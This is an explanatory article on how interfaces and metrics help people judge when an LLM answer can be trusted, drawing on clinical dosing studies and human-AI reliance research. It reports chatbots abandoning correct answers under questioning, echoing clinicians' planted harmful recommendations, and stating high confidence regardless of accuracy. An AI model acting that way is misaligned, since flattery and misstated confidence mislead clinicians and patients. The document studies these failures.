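# Interfaces that help people judge when an AI answer can be trusted

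## What does it mean to trust an AI answer the right amount?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained to produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person who asks one a question gets a fluent answer within seconds and then has to decide what to do with it. The interface, which includes the answer and everything around it on the screen, can help with that decision. Designers can add a confidence figure, mark doubtful passages, link to sources or make the reader pause. A reliability signal is any such feature that should show the user how likely the answer is to be right. Research on these signals draws on machine learning, psychology and an older engineering literature about autopilots and factory controls.

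Trusting a chatbot's answer about a drug dose can be dangerous when the answer looks rigorous but is wrong. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of six chatbots on three antibiotic cases between July and September 2025. One case was a two-year-old girl weighing 10 kg who had acute kidney and liver injury, was on a machine that continuously filtered her blood, and needed the antibiotic meropenem. In one run, Anthropic's chatbot Claude correctly worked out the machine's clearance (about 1,390 mL an hour) and applied standard equations for half-life. It then gave a dose of 320–400 mg a day without showing how the equations led to it. It also wrongly converted this dose to 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, which is ten times too high. The daily dose itself was too low, since the literature, as the investigators read it, supported 80–120 mg per kilogram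 per day, or 800–1,200 mg a day for this child. Hambrick and colleagues think such a show of rigour may be "more dangerous than providing no answer at all".

A doctor reading that answer can accept it and risk leaving an infection half-treated. The doctor can also check it against a drug reference or with a pharmacist, but that takes some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. Rejecting every such answer would mean discarding good ones too. Across the three cases, 94% of the doses from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, agreed with the literature, compared with 28% of those from Gemini. Hambrick and colleagues point out that hospitals without a kidney specialist or clinical pharmacist have the most reason to ask a chatbot and may be the least able to spot its mistakes.

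The study used only three cases, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but the problem remains. According to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, the best performer on the antibiotic cases, made mistakes in dosing a heart medication and summarised irrelevant research in response to a question about miscarriage.

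### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, such as accepting, changing or rejecting it. Trustworthiness is the property of a system that justifies trusting it, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a 2023 survey by Visser, Peters and colleagues of work on AI that explains its outputs.

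People's trust in a machine, which is an attitude, often doesn't match how much they rely on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A doctor who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its dose at the end of a long shift, and one who trusts it may ignore it because the ward's drug reference is quicker to open. An influential 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See object that this mixes up the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence. Their objection matters in practice because a design that raises trust scores on a questionnaire may leave people's decisions no better, or make them worse.

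Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart. That ability matters because becoming more or less trusting of every answer only trades one error for the other. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right. A reader who accepts them all over-relies 20 times, and a reader who rejects them all under-relies 80 times. A reader who tosses a coin over-relies about 10 times and under-relies about 40.

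Visser and colleagues doubt that lowering trust solves over-reliance, because it makes people rely less on all answers, when the aim is for them to rely on correct answers and not on wrong ones. They propose treating distrust as a separate dimension from trust, so that a person can expect good from a system while staying watchful for harm. They admit that research on this two-dimensional view has so far been based more on common sense than on evidence.

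Researchers disagree about when following an AI counts as a mistake. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu discuss an example from Fok and Weld in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure. In the rare case that the AI is wrong, an outcome-based definition still counts following it as over-reliance, while a strategy-based definition counts it as appropriate because it was the better bet. Most experiments grade by outcome, which works when the experimenters know the right answers beforehand. Chatbot users seldom know them, so the strategy-based definition fits daily life better, but it requires users to have a fair idea of how accurate the system is on that kind of question.

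### What research on automation had already found

These errors are older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. They called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effect on the people doing it. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

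Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which arise when designers forget how rare the condition being detected is. The same problem applies to warnings on AI answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a warning appears on 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it will appear on 45 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about two in three warnings will be false. A user who learns to ignore the warnings is responding sensibly, but will miss the 45 wrong answers that were correctly flagged.

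Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one cockpit study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce the power to idle. People's reports of their own caution are therefore weak evidence of how they will act.

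Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. People tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the machine makes fewer. Other experiments have found "algorithm appreciation", where people prefer the algorithm's advice. The task, the stakes and the person's expertise seem to affect which one appears. A designer therefore cannot assume that users trust algorithms too little, or too much, and correct only for that.

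Lee and See also require specificity, meaning that trust should depend on the particular function and the particular moment. For example, a clinician who had seen only OpenEvidence's antibiotic doses would have had good reason to trust it for those doses, but not for every other drug.

### Why chatbots make the problem harder

A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs in which most statements are true and one is false. Passi and colleagues note that most research on reliance assumes an answer is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, a 2026 test of five LLMs on questions from people living with HIV, the Chinese chatbot Doubao advised a gap of two hours between the drug rilpivirine and antacids, but clinical guidelines require four. Readers of such an answer need to know that one number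 is wrong, rather than having to accept or reject the whole answer.

An AI answer can be faulty because it leaves something out, such as a treatment, and marking its doubtful passages will not show readers what is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools on cases that primary-care doctors refer to specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

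Answers also change from one run to the next, because an LLM usually picks each next word partly by chance from a set of likely ones. When Hambrick and colleagues gave the same case to the same chatbot three times, the recommended daily dose varied by up to 1,000%, meaning that the highest was eleven times the lowest. But *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), which used data from real geriatric patients, found highly reproducible answers at two points in time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, and their quality on the study's own score ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot.

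The way an AI answer is written reveals little about whether it is correct. Passi and colleagues report that people often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, but an LLM produces all three whether or not the content is right. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, a 2025 comparison on German medical exam questions, found high accuracy but occasional explanations that were "highly plausible but incorrect". In one case, two of the chatbots chose the same wrong diagnosis, which was not among the options.

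Questioning a chatbot is an unsafe way to check its answer. LLMs often apologise and abandon a correct answer when a user asks whether they are sure, and they tend to repeat users' own views. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) measured the second tendency across 21 models by planting harmful recommendations in the clinician's own reasoning. GPT-5, on its high setting, repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful ones and 25.9% of those that could lead to death. When a chatbot agrees with a doctor's suggestion, its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

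### Calibration and discrimination

If the wording of an AI answer doesn't help people tell whether it is correct, a confidence figure might. These figures can come from sources such as the model's internal probabilities or the confidence estimates in its output. Regardless of the source, their usefulness depends on two separate properties.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers: of all the answers marked "80%", about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

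ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, accₘ the share of that group's answers that are right, and confₘ their average stated confidence. Zero is perfect, although the result depends somewhat on the choice of groups.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Imagine accepting only answers above some confidence threshold and sliding the threshold from high to low. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at each setting. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

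AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

A system can do perfectly on the first measure and poorly on the second. Suppose three systems each give the same 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, to a user who has time to check 250 and catches every error in the answers they check.

| System | Confidence displayed | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers left after checking the 250 least confident |
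|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "70%" on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | about 225 |
| B | "90%" on 750 answers (675 right), "10%" on 250 (25 right) | 0 | 0.86 | 75 |
| C | "99%" on the same 750, "60%" on the same 250 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 75 |

System A is perfectly calibrated. Its figure is the system's overall accuracy, which is useful to know once but doesn't help the user choose which answers to check, so the user checks at random and misses three errors in four. System C's confidence figures are all too high, but they are still far more useful for choosing what to check. An engineer with enough graded answers could also repair C by relabelling "99%" as "90%" and "60%" as "10%", but relabelling can't repair A because its right and wrong answers have the same number.

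Lee and See drew a similar distinction for people's trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and it has good "resolution" when it rises and falls noticeably with the machine's capability.

Real chatbots can behave much like system A. In the antibiotic study, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none of its 18. Neither pattern helps readers tell which answers are more reliable. *Don’t stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint, tested GPT-5-Chat on 20 cases of potassium replacement, where a small dosing error can stop a patient's heart. Average accuracy was 45%, or 65% when the prompt included dosing guidance from a panel of clinicians. Accuracy was judged against the panel's management, which is itself debatable, since outside clinicians agreed with it in only about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. GPT-5-Chat reported high confidence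 in every response, even though it rated at least three-quarters of the cases highly complex.

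## How do researchers measure whether people rely on AI correctly?

To judge whether someone relied on an AI correctly, a researcher needs to know what that person would have answered without it. If a doctor prescribes the dose a chatbot recommended, the prescription doesn't show whether the doctor followed the chatbot or already had that dose in mind. In most experiments, researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice.

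### The two-step task

In a two-step task, people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists had already used this design to study how people take advice from each other, calling the person who decides the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found that 20 used a task of this kind.

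Experimenters usually pick questions with known answers, so they can mark the participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer as right or wrong. This gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these combinations, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

The table below shows all three. Its last column uses the example of an invented person answering 100 yes-or-no questions. The person and the AI are both right on 45, only the AI is right on 25, only the person on 15, and neither on 15. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 questions where only the AI was right, and on 9 of the 15 where only the person was right. The person keeps every answer that the AI agrees with.

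| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 5 |
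| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 45 |

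The traditional view ignores the person's first answer. On yes-or-no questions, "appropriate reliance" then means the same as a correct final answer, so the invented person scores 71 out of 100. This view also counts 15 questions as over-reliance even though the person was already wrong and the AI only agreed.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the appropriateness view because of this problem. It counts only the four combinations in which only the person or only the AI was right at first. The reason is partly ethical, because a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of an AI is in a different position from one who would have been wrong anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same approach and adds that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases where the person's first answer matches the advice.

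Measures based on the appropriateness view leave out cases where the AI agrees with a user's mistake, so they don't count the harm that this agreement can cause. For example, a doctor who has the wrong dose in mind may not look it up if a chatbot agrees with it, and chatbots often repeat what their users already think.

Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in 2023 to measure how strongly an AI sways people towards right or wrong answers. They call a case "beneficial" if the final answer is right and "detrimental" if it is wrong. Their term "over-reliance" can confuse readers because it covers any switch from one's own answer to the AI's, even one that corrects a mistake. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

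### Switch rate, RAIR and RSR

The switch rate is the simplest measure that uses the person's first answer. It is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Someone who disagrees with the AI on 40 questions and switches on 29 has a switch rate of 72.5%. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number as a fraction of the distance between the two estimates. Someone who guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the changes made the answers more accurate.

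Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right, and it is the share on which the person took the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong, and it is the share on which the person held firm. For the invented person:

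RAIR = 20 / 25 = 0.80

RSR = 6 / 15 = 0.40

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse. Someone who switched at random on 72.5% of disagreements would get a RAIR of about 0.73 and an RSR of about 0.28. The invented person scores higher on both, so they can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

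The person's final accuracy is 71% (45 + 20 + 6), compared with 60% for the person alone and 70% for the AI alone. Picking the right side in every disagreement would have given 85%. The advice helped this person, but they could have done almost as well by accepting every AI answer.

Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for when a person with an AI will beat the AI alone, provided that nothing changes where the two already agree:

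RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong, and CA is the number that the person first got wrong and the AI got right. The left side is the number of correct answers the person keeps when the AI is wrong, and the right side is the number of times the person rejects the AI's correct advice. In the example, 6 is greater than 5, which accounts for the one-point lead.

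With a better AI, a person with the same habits can score lower than the AI would alone. Suppose only the AI is right on 35 questions and only the person on 5, with RAIR and RSR unchanged. The person now keeps their own correct answer on 2 questions but rejects the AI's correct answer on 7, so they score 75% when the AI alone would have scored 80%. If a study reports RAIR and RSR without these counts, readers can't tell whether involving the person improved accuracy.

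*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) expresses the dominance view's measures as odds ratios. "Automation bias" is the odds, across all 100 questions, that the person gives up a right answer for wrong advice (9 to 91), divided by the odds that they keep a right answer despite wrong advice (6 to 94). The result is about 1.55, and any value above 1 means that the person gave up a right answer for wrong advice more often than they kept one despite such advice. "Detrimental algorithmic aversion" is the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (5 to 95), divided by the odds of correcting it (20 to 80). The result is about 0.21, and lower is better.

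Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in different ways, so the same answers can produce very different rates. In the example, the AI is wrong on 30 questions and the person ends up wrong on 24 of them, so the traditional over-reliance rate is 80%. The person started out right on 15 of those 30 questions and ended up wrong on 9, so the rate based only on those 15 is 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 9 answers by all 40 disagreements, which gives 22.5%. Thirteen of their 22 experiments report over-reliance, and anyone comparing the figures has to check first what each one is a percentage of.

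Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on its measures. Sixteen of the experiments report the accuracy of final decisions, which doesn't show how people arrived at them, and only eight report under-reliance. By the reviewers' count, seven studies found that the design being tested improved reliance, five found that it worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Differences in measurement, tasks and participants may explain part of that spread.

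RAIR and RSR can detect effects that final accuracy misses, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 30% without highlights and 39% with them. RSR was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 54% without highlights and 56% with them.

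The finding is fragile, however. The difference in RAIR was barely statistically significant. RAIR also counts only the reviews that a person got wrong and the AI got right, and people were right a little over half the time, so each person's score was based on about four reviews.

### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

RAIR and RSR describe what a person did, but they do not directly show what kind of help that person needs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier studies. People with an AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance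 does not separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

To separate the two, Guo and colleagues imagine a perfectly rational chooser who sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, then picks the answer more likely to be right. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. The invented person follows the AI in 29 of 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 72.5%. A chooser who could always tell who was right would follow it in 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The person therefore over-relies in Guo and colleagues' sense, which concerns the overall rate rather than any single mistake. Their approach is a precise version of the strategy-based definition of appropriate reliance.

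The framework then compares four scores.

| Score | How to get it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever of the two is better on average | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | Choose the better answer in each case | 85 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Choose as well as possible, but follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did | 81 |
| Behavioural performance | What the real person scored | 71 |

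The figure of 81 assumes that the rational chooser must follow the AI in 29 disagreements. It follows the AI in the 25 where the AI is right and in 4 where the AI is wrong, and it keeps the person's right answer in the other 11. The chooser is therefore right on 36 disagreements, plus the 45 questions that the person and the AI both got right, for a total of 81.

Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 15 points here:

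Reliance loss = (85 − 81) / 15 ≈ 0.27

Discrimination loss = (81 − 71) / 15 ≈ 0.67

The remaining fifteenth is the one point by which the person beat the AI. So a general warning to trust the AI less could recover 4 points at most, while showing the person which pieces of advice were wrong could recover 10.

The benchmark of 85 is an upper bound because it assumes the chooser can always work out who is right, which the available information may not allow. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

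Suppose the 40 disagreements in the example fall into two recognisable kinds, and the AI is right on 20 out of 24 of the first kind but only 5 out of 16 of the second. The best policy is then to follow the AI only on the first kind, which gives a score of 76. Compared with that score, the person has achieved a sixth of the possible gain instead of a fifteenth. If nothing distinguished one disagreement from another, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and nobody could expect to beat 70. A reliability signal is useful in this framework if it lets people recognise kinds of cases they could not tell apart before.

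Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse published experiments, which changed how the results could be interpreted. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often in every version of the interface, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational chooser barely improved on it, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together with any interface.

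The framework's scores need not be counts of right answers, so they can also weight mistakes by their consequences, whereas RAIR and RSR weight all mistakes equally. For example, a wrong antibiotic dose can do more harm than a wrong guess about a hotel review.

### Asking for a first answer changes behaviour

All these measures require people to answer a question before they see the AI's advice, and answering first can affect how they respond to that advice. They have already thought about the question, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. Schemmer and colleagues think this could be why their participants accepted so little of the good advice.

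Guo and colleagues found some evidence that making a prediction before seeing the AI's changes how people rely on it. Their evidence came from a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction along with the question. Those who predicted first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own yet, so experiments that ask for one first may make people look more independent than they are in daily life.

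If researchers don't make people answer before seeing the AI's advice, they have to estimate what that first answer would have been. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting it from the answers of people who worked without AI, but note that this too only approximates real behaviour.

### Why agreement rates and trust questionnaires are not enough

An agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The invented person's rate is 89%, but it would have been 60% even if they had ignored the AI completely, because they agreed with it on 60 of the 100 questions before seeing any advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement cannot separate reliance from shared judgement. A knowledgeable person and an accurate AI will often agree even if neither influences the other.

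Combining results from right and wrong advice can also mislead. If an AI is right most of the time, a design that makes people follow it more will raise their overall score, even if it makes them less critical. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several types of data, adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). According to the paper, the overall gains therefore don't justify concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

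Trust questionnaires have a different weakness: they measure only an attitude, though they can measure it well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess how competently people use generative AI, reports that scores on a three-question trust scale changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and that the scores predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But the review concludes that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement.

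How much people trust an AI is often only weakly related to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI and found that only trust in its competence predicted reliance, with a modest standardised coefficient of 0.209.

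People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that they trusted AI less than human experts, citing its invented facts and shallow reasoning, but they relied on it more because social barriers kept them from turning to the experts.

Even if trust scores were more strongly linked to reliance, they would not show whether people rely on AI correctly. In the hotel review experiment, people with higher trust scores had higher RAIR and lower RSR, so they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. The highlighted words raised RAIR, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so a researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

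Many papers say they study "trust calibration", meaning how closely people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers measure this in largely the same way as appropriate reliance, although the two are different concepts. In a typical study, researchers vary how trustworthy the AI is and count how often people follow it. If Benk and Sokol are right, a paper that reports better-calibrated trust may not measure anyone's attitude, and its findings are best read as being about reliance. Such a study also can't test whether calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance, because it uses the same count for both.

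### When there is no single right answer

Benk and Sokol also object to the framework of Guo and colleagues, which they think works only when a decision is already well defined. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. If the question was which path is shorter, both the advice and the decision to trust it look fine. But the hiker actually needed to work out which question to ask, and whether to go on at all.

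The objection matters less for choosing a drug dose, where experts can usually agree on an acceptable range, than for deciding whether to change careers. Benk and Sokol would rather judge how people reach a decision than how it turns out. But they offer no way to measure this, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

Reliance on chatbots is hard to measure even when the facts are clear. The standard measures treat each answer as wholly right or wrong and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, assume that users decide at a single moment. In a long conversation, a chatbot may shape how users think about a problem before they have an answer that researchers could record. Users may also accept one paragraph of a reply and reject the next, or find an argument convincing but ignore the recommendation it supports.

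Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much came from the AI, though this doesn't show whether the AI's contribution was any good. They could also record whether people reached their goal, checking days or weeks later if necessary. By this second measure, people over-rely if they rely on the chatbot and don't get the result they wanted, so someone who sensibly followed good advice but had bad luck would count as over-relying.

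Another suggested method is to plant errors in a chatbot's answers and record whether users check them. Researchers then know which statements are wrong, as they seldom do when studying ordinary use. They can also study logs of real conversations, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) does, but these show only what users typed next. If a user reads a wrong dose and closes the window, the logs don't show whether they used that dose or checked it elsewhere.

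## How well do people judge AI answers without help?

Most chatbot users see no confidence figure or marked passages. They judge an answer from its text, their own knowledge and their general impression of chatbots. Researchers can test these judgments by asking people how likely an AI answer is to be right, then scoring their estimates for calibration and discrimination, as they would score the AI's own confidence.

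In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read 40 questions each, with an LLM's answers and explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects. GPT-4o mini, the small version of GPT-4o (2024), answered trivia questions.

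The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which the participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

### Readers do little better than chance

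When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.6 for all three models, which means that, given one right answer and one wrong one, they would be more confident in the right one about 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence would be higher for the right one at least 74% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and the corresponding difference in ECE the calibration gap. The table shows both measures, and its "matched wording" rows give the results for explanations worded to fit the model's confidence.

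| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| | People, usual wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE (lower is better) | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | People, usual wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

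The discrimination gap was large for every model, between 0.14 and 0.19. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the whole gap, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

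People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5's answers, their ECE was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else, and their slightly higher AUROC (0.600 against 0.579) could be due to chance. But few of these people were real experts. In the typical subject, participants expected to get between 30% and 45% of such questions right, when guessing would give 25%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a pharmacist would judge a chatbot's answer about a drug.

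### Longer answers seem more reliable

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of the model's real confidence. Even so, the long versions should have scored higher if their reasons had helped people spot mistakes.

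Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model with low internal confidence writes an explanation that sounds sure. The first is that developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that a model writes its text one piece at a time, so once it has given an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer. The experiment may have strengthened this second effect, because the researchers gave each model its chosen answer and asked for an explanation.

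### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The stated level of certainty strongly affected readers' trust. They trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked whether people would judge answers better if the model sounded unsure only when its internal confidence was low. They simulated this by keeping only the cases in their existing data where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

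In these cases, people closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model. They also became better calibrated, and for GPT-4o mini they were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which were somewhat too low. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result. But the AUROC for GPT-3.5's answers was still 0.649 when averaged over all possible cut-offs, compared with 0.589 for the usual wording.

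Judging the AI's answers better did not help participants give better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording did not change the participants' accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

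Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it says. For a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. In a version written to sound unsure, it suggested the joined carts might move in different directions, which is impossible. Another version gave a different option as the answer.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

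People can also decline to answer a question when they aren't sure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to an AI affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model by the Chinese company StepFun. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

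In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers from the same model. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with access to it.

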